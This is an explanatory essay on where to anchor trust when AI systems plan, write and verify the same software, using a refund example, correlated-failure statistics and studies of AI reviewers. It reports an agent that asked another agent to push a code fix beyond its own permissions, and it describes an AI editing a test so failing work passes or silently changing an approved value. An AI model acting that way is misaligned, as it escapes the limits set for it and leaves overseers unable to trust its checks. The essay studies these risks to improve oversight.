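# Where to anchor trust when AI systems plan, build and verify the same artifact

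## What goes wrong when one AI system plans, builds and checks the same work

The decision about whether an AI-written program is fit to use rests on tests, reviews and occasionally mathematical proofs. AI systems now often write these checks as well as the program and the plan behind both. If the plan contains a mistake, the program and the checks can share it, and a passing check then shows only that the system's work is internally consistent. Deciding where to anchor trust means finding a standard that does not come from the system's own work and checking the work against it.

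The same difficulty arises for a proof, a policy or a report, so general terms help. The *artifact* is the thing being built. The *generator* is the AI model or agent that produces it (an agent is a model that can use tools, for instance to edit files and run commands). The *verifier* is whatever accepts or rejects the artifact, which may be another AI model, a test suite, a proof checker or a person. Most of the evidence on the problem comes from software.

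### From request to release

A software change typically goes through seven steps. Somebody requests a feature. A plan breaks the request into pieces of work and settles what the request left open. A *specification* states, in plain or formal language, what the program must do. The code is written next, and tests run it on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected answers. A reviewer then looks for errors that the tests missed, and finally the change goes out to users. Many teams never write a separate specification, but some document or conversation serves the same purpose.

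AI can now take part in every step after the request. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, writes about 80% of the code the company merges, according to Clinton's *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. An internal agent merges more than half of all code, while engineers set the intent and are responsible for final approval. In April 2026, Google's chief executive said AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous fall, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Google's engineers still approve that code.

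The team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has also handed most of the checking to AI. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) follows a typical change. Claude first runs the tests, and a second agent reads the change without seeing the first agent's working conversation. Once the change becomes a pull request (a formal proposal to merge it), several agents look for bugs in parallel, others vote on each finding, and a separate pass looks for security flaws. A classifier then decides whether zero, one or two people must approve the change, although some parts of the code always need a person's approval. The team works this way because of the volume of changes. In Anthropic's main shared repository, the number landing each day rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September.

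Between June and September, the team's merged pull requests more than doubled and the share it had to revert fell by more than 40%, so the process works by the team's own measure. But a team reverts a change only after somebody notices a problem, so the revert rate can miss errors that give nobody a reason to look.

### A refund that passes every check

Suppose a subscription costs €30 for 30 days and a customer cancels on day 10. The contract counts the day of cancellation as used, so 20 days remain and the refund is €20.

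The company asks its AI system to add refunds for customers who cancel early. The request doesn't say whether the day of cancellation counts as used, so the AI has to decide, and its plan treats that day as unused. Under the plan, the customer has used nine days and should get €21. For a price *p*, a period of *n* days and a cancellation on day *d*, the refund is *p*(*n* − *d*)/*n* under the contract and *p*(*n* − *d* + 1)/*n* under the plan, which the rest of the pipeline follows.

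| Step | What the AI system produces | Refund for day 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | A decision to refund all unused days, including the day of cancellation | €21 |
| Specification | The formula *p*(*n* − *d* + 1)/*n* | €21 |
| Code | A function that computes the formula | €21 |
| Tests | A case for day 10, with similar cases for other days | €21 expected |
| Review | A comparison of the code with the plan, with no findings | €21 accepted |
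| Release | Payments to customers, with no crash and no alert | €21 paid |

These checks all worked correctly, since the code does match the specification and the tests do pass. More tests wouldn't help, because the error is always one day's price, whichever day is tested, and the AI would calculate each new expected answer with the same formula. De Moura (2026) makes the general point in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that testing finds nothing when the tests and the code share the same wrong assumptions.

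A more thorough review can even make things worse. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* recommends that customers have Claude compare each change with the written specification and plan. In the worked example, this catches an error in a panel on an insurer's website, which fetches claim data every time the page redraws. The plan requires the panel to store the data because an older system behind it allows only 50 requests a second, a limit that a reviewer who looked at the code alone would not have known about. In the refund example, however, Claude would approve €21. If a programmer who knew the contract wrote code that pays €20, Claude would object because that code departs from the plan.

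The refund artifact meets its specification, but the specification does not state what the company meant. The pipeline has checked only the first point, which software engineers call verification, and not the second, which they call validation. Chen and Cheng (2026), in *A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development*, base their method on this distinction. They write S for the specification, P for the program, T for the tests and W for the world the program has to serve. Machines check that P and T each conform to S and that P passes T, and humans judge whether S fits W. In the refund example, S, P and T all give €21, but W gives €20. Chen and Cheng use the term "false green" for this condition, in which every check against the specification passes and the product is still wrong.

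They also suggest why such errors have become harder to spot. A programmer who misunderstood a requirement sometimes left signs of it, such as awkward code or code that failed to compile. An AI model can express the same misunderstanding in fluent code that a reader has no reason to question.

### Who checks the checker

Adding another checker leads to what *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) calls a recursive assurance problem: if one model writes a change and another approves it, what independent evidence remains? Whether a new reviewer would catch the error in the refund code depends on where it gets its idea of the right answer. If it relies on the plan, it will confirm €21, and so will a further reviewer who checks the first against the plan. If it relies on the contract, it will find the error because it has the contract, and the number of reviewers hardly matters. Otherwise it has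 to guess, from its training, what contracts of this kind usually provide.

Without a specification, AI reviewers have to guess what code should do, and they guess fairly well about common mistakes but badly about local rules. In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) planted one bug in each of five short functions, and each bug violated only the conventions of a particular trade. Four AI reviewers, two of them built on Anthropic models, read each function five times without a specification. All four caught a billing error every time, but in 20 runs none caught a breach of the medical coding rule that a code for the external cause of an injury may not be the principal diagnosis. In another function, Zietsman swapped the fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft. Gemini caught the swap in all five runs, but Claude described the swapped values as the correct rule in all five.

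The experiment was very small, with only five planted bugs, and newer models may well have learned more of these published rules. But the refund clause is a harder case than any of them. If the contract is private, it isn't in any model's training data, and even a more capable model can't supply terms it has never seen.

A reviewer from another company often helps. The blogger paddo, who described the Claude Code process as Claude reviewing Claude "all the way down" in *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026), checked a personal log of 51 cases in which a second model reviewed a change that Claude had already passed. The second model found a serious bug in 29 of them. This is a good reason not to rely on a single model, though one person's log is weak evidence of the rate elsewhere. But it doesn't show that the second model would have known about the cancellation day. Zietsman likewise notes that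 different models make less similar mistakes, but without an outside reference they still compare code with code.

*Feedback, Evidence, and Trust* (2026), a textbook chapter on AI-assisted hardware design, argues that components built on a single model do not become independent by having different prompts or names. Their independence depends on what they have in common, including training data, model family, objective and sources of evidence. Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, disagrees, writing that review agents with narrow, distinct tasks do not share biases and blind spots. The chapter's argument is stronger. Clinton reports that Anthropic's automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service, which is a real benefit but does not show that the agents err independently. Agents that all take the refund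 rule from one plan also share the plan's mistake, however narrow their tasks are.

Adding checkers either continues indefinitely or becomes circular, with the plan used to justify the tests and the tests used to justify the plan. The chain of checks can stop only at something whose authority does not depend on another check by the same pipeline. Chen and Cheng say it can stop in two places. One is a fact that a machine can check directly, such as whether a compiler accepts a program. The other is a ruling by people entitled to make it. The contract is such a ruling. It settles what the company owes even if it is unwise or badly drafted, so the end of the chain need not be infallible.

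The check must compare the work against something that the pipeline neither produced nor can alter. If the AI summarizes the contract and then tests its code against the summary, the check is circular, because any misreading of the clause about the cancellation day will be in the summary too. If a person wrote the expected answer, €20, but the AI can edit the file, the AI can make a failing test pass by changing the test, which is easier than rethinking the plan. For this reason, Chen and Cheng block their AI from writing to the records of its own test verdicts.

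"Cannot alter" has to cover indirect routes as well. Clinton describes an agent at Anthropic that investigated production failures and had permission only to write documents, post in company channels and read logs. After a model upgrade, it messaged another Claude agent that could write code and asked it to push a fix. A human review stopped the change.

### Anchors and the trusted base

An *anchor* is a standard or check that the pipeline did not derive from its own output and cannot change. For the refund, an anchor could be a single test. An employee reads the contract, writes a test that requires a cancellation on day 10 to return €20, and stores it where the AI can run it but not edit it. When the AI's code returns €21, the test fails and somebody has to find out why.

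The *trusted base* is everything that must be right for a passing verdict to be reliable. Before the employee wrote the test, the trusted base for "this refund is correct" included the AI's plan, though nobody had decided to trust it. The test removes the plan from the base, at least for day 10, because a mistake in the plan about that day would no longer go unnoticed. The base still includes the employee's reading of the contract, the protection on the file, the software that runs the test, and the setting that stops a change from merging when the test fails. An anchor makes the trusted base smaller and easier to inspect but doesn't eliminate it.

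Mathematical proof can make part of the trusted base very small. De Moura recommends having a kernel of a few thousand lines check every step of a proof, so that nobody has to trust the AI that found it. But people still have to trust that the AI proved the right statement. A flawless proof that the code implements the formula in the table would prove that customers get €21. De Moura accepts that specifications don't settle who decides what "correct" means.

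An anchor can therefore fail in two ways. It has *integrity* if it is still what its owner approved, and *adequacy* if it correctly expresses what its owner meant. Suppose the employee misreads the contract and approves a test that expects €21. The file protection works, and the test always matches the approved copy. This anchor has integrity but not adequacy, so the wrong refund will pass for as long as the test stays in place.

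Suppose the protection lapses, and an agent reads the contract, notices the employee's slip and changes €21 to €20 without asking anyone. The test now matches what the employee meant but not what the employee approved, so it has adequacy without integrity. An agent that can make this correction could also change a correct €20 to €21, and a passing result would look the same in both cases. Under Chen and Cheng's rules, an AI may draft an amendment to its standards, and may even carry it out, but only a person may approve it.

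Integrity and adequacy also need different upkeep. A program can test integrity by comparing the file with the approved copy. To test adequacy, somebody has to check the anchor against the contract repeatedly, because an anchor can become inadequate without being changed. If the company rewrites its contract next year so that the cancellation day counts as unused, a test that expects €20 will then be wrong. Chen and Cheng list this as one of three ordinary ways a document drifts from its source. The others are an update that reaches only some copies and a transcription that was wrong from the start.

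There are three broad kinds of anchor. A formal specification states the requirement in mathematical language, so a proof checker can confirm that the code meets it for every possible day of cancellation. A frozen test pairs an input with an expected answer, and the generator may run it but not change it. A human-owned checkpoint holds the work until a named person has judged it. For the refund, that person would need to compare the plan with the contract.

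## Tracing what each check was derived from

In the refund example, the tests, the review and the alerts after release all accepted €21 because all three took the expected amount from the AI's plan. A designer can find this kind of dependence before anything goes wrong by writing down what each check was derived from.

The procedure is to list everything that can accept or reject the artifact and record five facts about each item: who wrote it, what its author had read, which model it uses, what it reads when it runs, and who can change it. The table does this for the refund, assuming that the AI wrote its tests after the code and that the alert fires when a payment differs from the specified amount. The employee's test, in the last row, is the anchor.

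| Check | Who wrote it | What its author had read | Model it uses | What it reads when it runs | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's tests | The AI system | Plan, specification and code | The generator's model, for the expected answers | The code's output and the stored answers | The AI system |
| AI review | The AI system | Plan | The generator's model | Code and plan | The AI system, by editing the plan |
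| Payment alert | The AI system | Specification | None | Payments and the specified formula | The AI system, by editing the specification |
| Employee's test | An employee | Contract | None | The code's output and the stored answer, €20 | The employee |

The next step is to trace each expected answer back to its origin. The €21 in the tests comes from the formula in the specification, which follows the plan. The alert uses the same formula, and the review relies on the plan directly. All three checks therefore depend on a choice the AI made itself, so on this point they count as one check. The employee's test is based on the contract, which the pipeline didn't write.

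Tracing individual facts is better than tracing whole checks. The price and length of the subscription came from the company, so if the AI typed €3 instead of €30 in the code, its own tests could catch the error. The same tests can verify the arithmetic, but not whether the cancellation day is right.

The material a check reads when it runs matters because a reviewer can pick up the generator's mistake from it. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested review agents on 1,800 past code changes, each with a bug that people later confirmed. Some agents missed bugs because they trusted a misleading description of the change or a misleading comment in the code. If the generator wrote that description, it belongs in the table as a source.

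The last column should show who controls the check as well as who can edit it. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) adapts an engineering standard for independent verification to AI agents. It requires that the builder's process cannot start, configure or stop the verifier, and that the verifier's objective does not depend on the builder's success. A verifier rewarded when the release goes ahead has the same incentive as the builder to pass weak work.

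### Four ways to separate a check from the generator

When the table shows that a check shares a source with the generator, a designer can run the check in a fresh context, use a different model, withhold information from the check, or change the order of work. Each change removes a different dependence.

A fresh context is a new session without the conversation in which the generator did its work. It removes the generator's arguments for its own choices and its bias toward its own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write code patches and rate their correctness from 0 to 10. In a new session, the ratings ranked a working patch above a failing one about 99% of the time. The figure fell to 92% when the patch was in the model's own previous turn, and to 89% when the model wrote and rated it in a single reply. Most of the inflation in ratings went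 to incorrect patches, and a larger reasoning budget did not reliably reduce it. The conversation mattered more than stated authorship, since telling a model that it had written the patch had little effect.

The benefit for ordinary review may be modest. In a small experiment with 150 errors inserted into 30 artifacts, *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) found that a review in a fresh session did better than a second review in the original session, but not significantly better than a single review there.

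Using a different model as the verifier removes mistakes that come from one model's training, but only to the extent that the two models were trained differently. That difference has to be measured. In Sion and April's experiment, a verifier from a second provider added nothing.

Withholding information from the verifier prevents errors in that information from affecting its checks. Sion and April argue that a second agent helps only if it does not inherit the first agent's misreading through the code, the rationale or the tests. A designer can also withhold tests from the generator so that it cannot write code merely to pass them.

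Changing the order of work is the surest way to withhold the code, because nobody can read code that doesn't exist yet.

None of these removes an error in a specification that both sides use. Even a model from another company, working in a new session with no access to any code, would write tests that expect €21 if it derived them from the refund specification. Sion and April accept this limit and leave a person to judge whether the specification captures the requirement.

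A separate verifier can still help that person by asking questions. Sion and April deliberately left five points open in the specification of one test program, including whether a case-insensitive search must also ignore case for letters outside the basic English alphabet. A verifier that had seen only the specification raised this point in four of five runs. Neither the builder nor a verifier that had the code from the start ever raised it.

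Such a verifier finds nothing to ask about in the refund specification, because the formula is exact. But the original request left a gap, and the AI chose how to fill it. A verifier that also reads the request might notice that choice and send the question to somebody who knows the contract.

### When the test writer has read faulty code

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured what happens when a model tests its own faulty code. The five models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini. Each wrote ten solutions to every task in three public sets of Python problems. From the solutions that ran but gave wrong answers, the researchers dropped any that failed more than half of the reference tests, since those faults were too easy to find. For each task, they kept the remaining solution whose fault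 was hardest to find.

The same model then wrote tests under several conditions. In one, it continued the conversation in which it had produced the faulty code, as often happens when a programmer works with a coding assistant. In another, it started a new session with only the task description. A test detected the fault if it failed on the faulty code and passed on a correct reference solution. Tests written after the code detected about 14% of the faults, against 25% for tests written independently. All five models detected more faults without the code, by 8 to 18 percentage points.

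Seeing the code accounts for much of the drop in fault detection, even without the earlier conversation. When a model started a new session with both the code and the description, it detected on average 13 percentage points fewer faults than with the description alone. With only the code, it detected just another 2 points fewer. The models mostly relied on the code when they could see it, so starting a new session helps little if the test writer then reads the code.

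Better prompting did not solve the problem. Konstantinou and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step, summarize the code first, or question their own tests afterward, but with each method, detection stayed 13 to 16 points below that of tests written from the description alone. Self-questioning led Claude Haiku 4.5 to write 7,789 tests instead of 4,374, and it still found fewer faults. The tests ran more than 90% of the program's lines in almost every condition, so skipped code does not explain the failures.

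The most likely explanation is the accuracy of the expected results. Tests written from the description reached the faulty behavior less often than the others in many cases, but when they reached it, their expected result was more likely to be correct.

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, observed the wrong answers directly. They took 318 Java methods with real bugs from Defects4J, a public collection with a buggy and a fixed version of each program. They had eleven models write tests and ran each test on both versions. A test that passes on the buggy version and fails on the fixed one requires the buggy behavior, while a test with the opposite results exposes the bug.

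One of the buggy methods compares two pieces of text and wrongly returns "false" when they contain the same characters but are stored as different types. A model that had read this code wrote a test that requires "false".

| What the model read before writing tests | Tests that endorsed the bug | Tests that exposed the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy code | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| Buggy code and an AI-written description of it | 3.80% | 3.17% |
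| The AI-written description alone | 2.69% | 4.50% |
| Only the surrounding code | 1.62% | 2.52% |
| Fixed code | 0.46% | 8.51% |

Most tests neither endorsed nor exposed the bug, because the buggy and fixed versions behave alike on most inputs. But a test written from the buggy code was more likely to endorse the bug than to expose it. When tests were written from the fixed code, almost none endorsed the bug and nearly three times as many exposed it. The last row is only for comparison, since a team that had the fixed code would not need to find the bug.

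More capable models may show the same effect. The study's reasoning models endorsed bugs in 4.61% of tests, against 2.94% for the others, though the exact rates are probably out of date because the study used models from 2025. The models that wrote the most useful tests from fixed code also wrote the most bug-endorsing tests from buggy code, perhaps because a model that follows code closely also reproduces its errors more faithfully.

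The AI-written description is a partial remedy for old code that has no specification. A model describes what the method seems meant to do, and the test writer receives this description instead of the code. Giving the test writer both the description and the code changed little.

A description derived from buggy code can also preserve the bug. Even when Zhao and colleagues asked the models to look for mistakes before writing the description, 15% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's descriptions and 21% of Qwen3-Coder-Plus's preserved the bug. These descriptions led to more than half of the cases in which the tests treated a bug as correct behavior. In a dependency table, such a description counts as derived from the code, even if its file is named "specification".

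Sion and April's experiment seems at first to contradict these studies. They planted 46 defects in three small services and used Claude Sonnet 5.5 as both builder and verifier. The verifier detected 93.7% of the defects when it had read the builder's code and 90.6% when it had read only the specification.

But the builder's own code was correct in every run. The planted defects were in altered copies of a separate reference version, so the verifier had read correct code. The result therefore fits what Zhao and colleagues found with fixed code. Reading code helps a test writer when the code is correct but misleads it when the code is faulty, and a team doesn't know in advance which kind it has.

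### What tests gain from a specification

A test writer that isn't shown the code still needs something to read instead. For *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) wrote short requests for small Python functions that left some edge cases unstated, as real requests often do. They also listed about five rules for each function. For a function that keeps a number within a range, one rule required an error if the lower limit is above the upper one.

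A model wrote each function from the request alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which never saw the code, then wrote one set of tests from the rules and another of the same size from the request plus an instruction to cover invalid inputs and edge cases. On the eight main tasks, 30 of the 48 programs had bugs. The tests written from the rules caught all 30, and those written from the request caught 18.

The content of the rules mattered far more than their format. The tester caught 27 of the 30 bugs when it received the rules as a single paragraph, but only two when it had to divide the task into separate behaviors and test each one without the rules.

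The rules also reduced false alarms, in which a test rejects correct code. On three trickier tasks, tests written without rules rejected correct code in 33% of checks, and tests written from rules never did. Without rules, the rate rose to 68% when Python's standard library supplied the right answers. For example, the tester assumed that zero must cause an error in a function that turns a number into a spreadsheet column name, but the reference version returns empty text.

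*Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) reports a similar pattern. In a sample of 100 invalid AI-written tests, 28 required behavior that was not in the specification and 15 came from misreading the description. False alarms are a safety problem as well as an inconvenience, because people learn to ignore a gate that often rejects good work.

The direction of Haeri and Ghelichi's result is more certain than its size. When they repeated the comparison through a different interface, the same tester caught all 30 bugs even without the rules. The functions were small, and the rules made no difference on algorithmic problems whose descriptions were already complete.

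Their finding most relevant to the refund concerns who writes the rules. When Claude derived them from the request, the tests caught only 47% of the bugs, because the rules restated the request and missed what it left out. When the researchers told Claude to prioritize errors and boundary cases, the tests caught every bug but also rejected 33% of the correct programs. For instance, Claude had decided that Roman numerals must be in capitals, but the reference version accepts "iv". The refund plan went wrong in the same way, by filling a gap in the request with a plausible rule.

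Haeri and Ghelichi also deliberately damaged the rule lists. Leaving out the rules about invalid input cut detection from 30 bugs to 6. Adding a wrong rule that matched the buggy behavior left detection at 30, but only because the correct rule was still on the list and its test still failed. The refund specification lacks that safeguard because it contains only the wrong rule.

### Write the tests before the code

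These studies support deriving the tests from the specification before the code exists, in a session separate from the generator's. The order matters because it keeps the test writer from seeing the code. This is also possible after the code exists, as in the sessions that gave Konstantinou and colleagues their better result. But a team can confirm the order from the project's history, while it is harder to show that a later session never opened the code.

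Questions that come up while writing the tests should go to a person before the generator starts. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026) examined 44 AI-written Python modules and found that the most important fix was to freeze the required behavior before generating code and have people settle any questions about it. Modules with tighter specifications also passed more of the human-written tests that the AI had not seen.

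Tests written after the code are still a useful addition, because they can target parts of the program that nobody could foresee. Sion and April combined both kinds over repeated runs, using a verifier that could add tests after reading the code but could not change the earlier ones. In 27 cases only the earlier tests caught the defect, in 7 only the later tests did, and in 186 both did.

In the refund example, the rule means that the test author no longer reads the code. The test author still reads the plan and the specification, so the tests still check for €21.

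Even where the specification is right, a detection rate of 25% is low. Konstantinou and colleagues excluded the easiest faults and mostly used small models, so 25% is not the share of all bugs that such tests would catch. But stronger models also miss many defects. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents detailed specifications of 165 open-source applications and asked for complete test suites. It planted an average of 74 defects in each application, each breaking one requirement. Claude Opus 5's test suites caught 55.5% of the defects, and GPT-6 Astra's caught 50.1%.

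The agents seem to have understood the specifications, since at least 94% of these two models' tests were valid. But they tried too few combinations of inputs. One specification says that a search command accepts several files, and a planted defect made the program ignore the second file. GPT-5.6 Sol tested the command with only one file and missed the defect. Combining three models' test suites raised the share of defects caught only from 54% to 59%.

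Most teams also work from much weaker specifications. When Egashira and colleagues replaced their specification with the developers' documentation for 30 of the applications, GPT-5.6 Sol's detection rate fell from 25.5% to 4.0%.

Test suites can miss faults even when they include the right inputs. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) supplied fault-triggering inputs and an explicit description of the intended behavior, but the corrected test suites still detected at most about 30% of faults. A suite can therefore be valid and independent of the code while leaving many requirements unchecked. For this reason, Sion and April want the verifier's report to list what remains unverified for each requirement instead of giving a single pass rate.

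## Estimating how often generator and verifier fail together

A verifier with its own model, session and sources can still accept the generator's mistakes, because some tasks are hard for both. If the generator gets 7.8% of tasks wrong and the verifier misses 11.5% of defects, multiplying the two rates suggests that about 0.9% of tasks will end in an *escaped defect*, a defect that passes every check. This estimate assumes that the verifier does as well on the tasks the generator gets wrong as it does on the rest. If it does worse on them, the two have a *correlated failure*, meaning they go wrong on the same cases more often than they would if their errors were independent. The true rate of escaped defects can then be several times higher than the estimate.

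### Why errors coincide on hard tasks

Engineers studied this problem long before AI wrote code. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. This would be very reliable if the versions failed independently, but Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* why they generally don't.

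Let θ(*x*) be the share of programmers in a large population whose programs fail on input *x*. Two programs picked at random both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, this equals the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of θ. The variance is zero only if every input is equally likely to cause a failure. Otherwise the two programs fail together more often than independence predicts, even if their authors worked separately.

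Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin therefore lands tails half the time overall, so if they were independent, both would land tails in 25% of tosses. Both actually land tails in 26%, the average of 0.4² and 0.6², because they share the same condition on each toss, even though neither coin influences the other.

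The effect is small for coins but can be large for rare failures. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical examples, the average program fails on one input in 5,000. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote of five would fail on fewer than one input in a billion, but under their model it takes 17 programs to reach that rate.

The same reasoning applies to a generator and a verifier, with one change. They do different jobs, so each needs its own function. Let *g*(*x*) be the probability that the generator gets task *x* wrong, and *v*(*x*) the probability that the verifier accepts the error when it does. Writing E for the average over tasks, the share of tasks that end in an escaped defect is

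E[*gv*] = E[*g*]E[*v*] + Cov(*g*, *v*).

Multiplying the two averages gives the estimate E[*g*]E[*v*]. The covariance, Cov(*g*, *v*), is positive if the verifier tends to be weak on the same tasks as the generator.

Suppose 90% of the requests a company gives its AI contain everything the AI needs to know, and 10% leave out a detail it needs, as the refund request did. On the complete requests, the generator errs 2% of the time and the verifier accepts 5% of the errors. On the incomplete ones, the generator errs 60% of the time and the verifier accepts 70% of the errors, because it tends to fill the gap in the same plausible way as the generator. Averaged over all requests, the two rates are the 7.8% and 11.5% above.

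In 1,000 tasks, the generator makes 18 errors on complete requests, and the verifier accepts about one of them. The generator makes 60 errors on open requests, and the verifier accepts 42 of them. So 4.3% of tasks end in an escaped defect, nearly five times the 0.9% that multiplication gave. The covariance accounts for 3.4 of those 4.3 percentage points.

A trial can easily miss how often the generator and verifier fail together. When a trial plants defects evenly across the tasks to test the verifier, 90% of the defects land on complete requests. If planted defects are as easy to spot as real ones on the same task, the trial gives a *false acceptance rate* (the share of wrong artifacts that the verifier accepts) of 11.5%. But the generator makes more than three quarters of its errors on open requests, and the verifier accepts 55% of the generator's errors overall.

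### What another verifier adds

Suppose the company runs the verifier a second time and releases an artifact only if both runs accept it. If the two runs err independently within each task, 2.9% of tasks still end in an escaped defect. Multiplying the averages would give an estimate of only 0.1%.

Even 2.9% may be optimistic, because a model often repeats its mistakes. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) looked for questions to which a model gave the same wrong answer in its default response and in all 15 further samples. On a set of science questions, other errors became much rarer as models grew larger, but these repeated errors did not. If the verifier's second run only repeats its first, the company's figure returns to 4.3%.

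A verifier with different weaknesses helps far more. The table compares several arrangements for the same generator. In each pair, both verifiers must accept. The calculations assume that errors are independent within a task.

| Verifiers | Errors the added verifier misses on complete / open requests | Tasks with an escaped defect |
|---|---|---|
| The original verifier alone | – | 4.3% |
| The original, run twice | 5% / 70% | 2.9% |
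| The original, run three times with a majority vote | 5% / 70% | 4.7% |
| The original and a stronger verifier | 5% / 10% | 0.42% |
| The original and a verifier with the same average | 11.7% / 10% | 0.43% |

The last row matters most for choosing a verifier. The verifier in that row misses 11.5% of evenly planted defects, the same as the original, so it would look no better in a trial. But paired with the original, it does almost as well as the stronger verifier, because nearly all the benefit comes from the open requests.

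The majority vote does worse than a single verifier because, on open requests, each run is more likely than not to accept an error, and a majority of runs is even more likely to accept it. Eckhardt and Lee found the same effect for programs. On inputs where most of the population of program versions fails, adding versions makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

Covariance can also be negative. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, both programs come from one population, so the extra term is a variance and can't fall below zero. Littlewood and Miller extended the model to two different development methods, where the inputs that are hard for one method may be easy for the other. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain in *Modelling software design diversity* that designers would prefer negative covariance even to independence. The verifier in the last row is a mild example. Used alone, it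 would let defects escape in 0.8% of tasks, slightly fewer than the 0.9% that multiplication predicts.

A designer should therefore look for a verifier that is strong where the generator is weak. The evidence on whether real programs and models differ in this way is mostly discouraging.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two universities write the same program without discussing it. The program reads simulated radar data and determines whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million more.

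Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the others succeeded on more than 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. In one case, more than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking the angle between them, and forgot that the angle can be 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson's explanation was that some parts of the problem were harder to get right. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to clean up, or a shared teacher, since the common faults they had analyzed all appeared at both universities.

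Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with 115 expected if they had failed independently. Using different languages didn't remove the overlap. Of the 146 pairs of programs that were written in different languages and both had failures, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

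Many of the programs made the same mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they computed the circle that passes through all three. For a long, flat triangle, that circle can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains the points.

Ron and colleagues nevertheless argue that redundancy is worthwhile. They formed every possible group of three programs, and a majority vote cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. These averages somewhat overstate the benefit, since a single very bad program caused more than half of all the individual failures. A better comparison is the share that never failed, which was 68% for groups and 56% for single programs. Voting removed errors unique to one program, but the groups that did fail had 416 failures on average, close to the maximum of 419, which suggests that in most of them at least two members had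 the same mistake.

Both experiments used a single problem. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems, using five languages and three prompt styles. They discarded programs that failed a few basic tests. Of the rest, 88% were fully correct on average, and a majority vote of five raised this to 91%.

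Voting among groups of three programs achieved 43% of the gain it would have achieved if the programs had failed independently, and voting among groups of five achieved 44%. When all the programs came from one model, the figures were 27% and 24%. Changing the programming language helped a little, and changing the prompt hardly helped at all. Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, where a team most needs a second opinion.

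No combination of models did better than the best model alone. The strongest pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached 97%, while GPT-OSS alone reached 98%. The study left out the largest frontier models, and contest problems differ from ordinary software. But contest problems also state their requirements unusually clearly, so the failures are unlikely to come from gaps in the request. In real projects, such gaps are an additional source of shared error.

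### When a model checks its own answers

Most AI verifiers read an answer and judge it rather than write a second program. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied this task with 37 open-weight models on nine sets of questions, from Sudoku to social science. It measured each generator-verifier pair by its *verifier gain*, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct (the verifier's precision) minus the share of all the generator's answers that are correct.

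When a generator is usually right, a verifier's accuracy depends mostly on how often it accepts correct artifacts. The generator in the example above gets 92.2% of tasks right, so a verifier that accepts everything is 92.2% accurate but has zero gain. A verifier that accepts 90% of the correct artifacts and 10% of the wrong ones is only 90% accurate, but 99.1% of what it accepts is correct, so its gain is 6.9 percentage points.

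Verifier gain estimates how much a system improves if the generator keeps trying until the verifier accepts. Lu and colleagues confirmed that it predicts the results of up to ten attempts well, but each attempt gives the verifier another chance to accept a bad answer. The measure does not account for what is lost when the verifier rejects correct work.

Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from having a model of another family check them. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted. Training models to reason improved their checking of other families' answers, but they accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from checking themselves. Lu and colleagues suggest that such models already check their work while solving a problem, so another pass adds little. They found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of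 answers from Qwen3 models, compared with 1 to 2% for two older families.

The benefit of verification also depended on the task. It was greatest in mathematics and logic, where checking an answer can be much easier than finding one, as with a filled Sudoku grid. It was smaller for factual questions, because checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as supplying it.

A model might accept its own errors simply because it is lenient, or because its errors are unusually convincing. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separated these explanations using questions about medical images. Each of six models judged wrong answers from all six, in a fresh session and without being told which model had produced them. The analysis adjusted for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each generator's errors were.

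All six models were still more likely to accept a wrong answer when it was their own, with odds 2.32 to 8.53 times as high. For a model that accepts half of the comparable errors of other models, this means accepting 70% to 90% of its own. A fresh session is therefore not enough to remove this bias.

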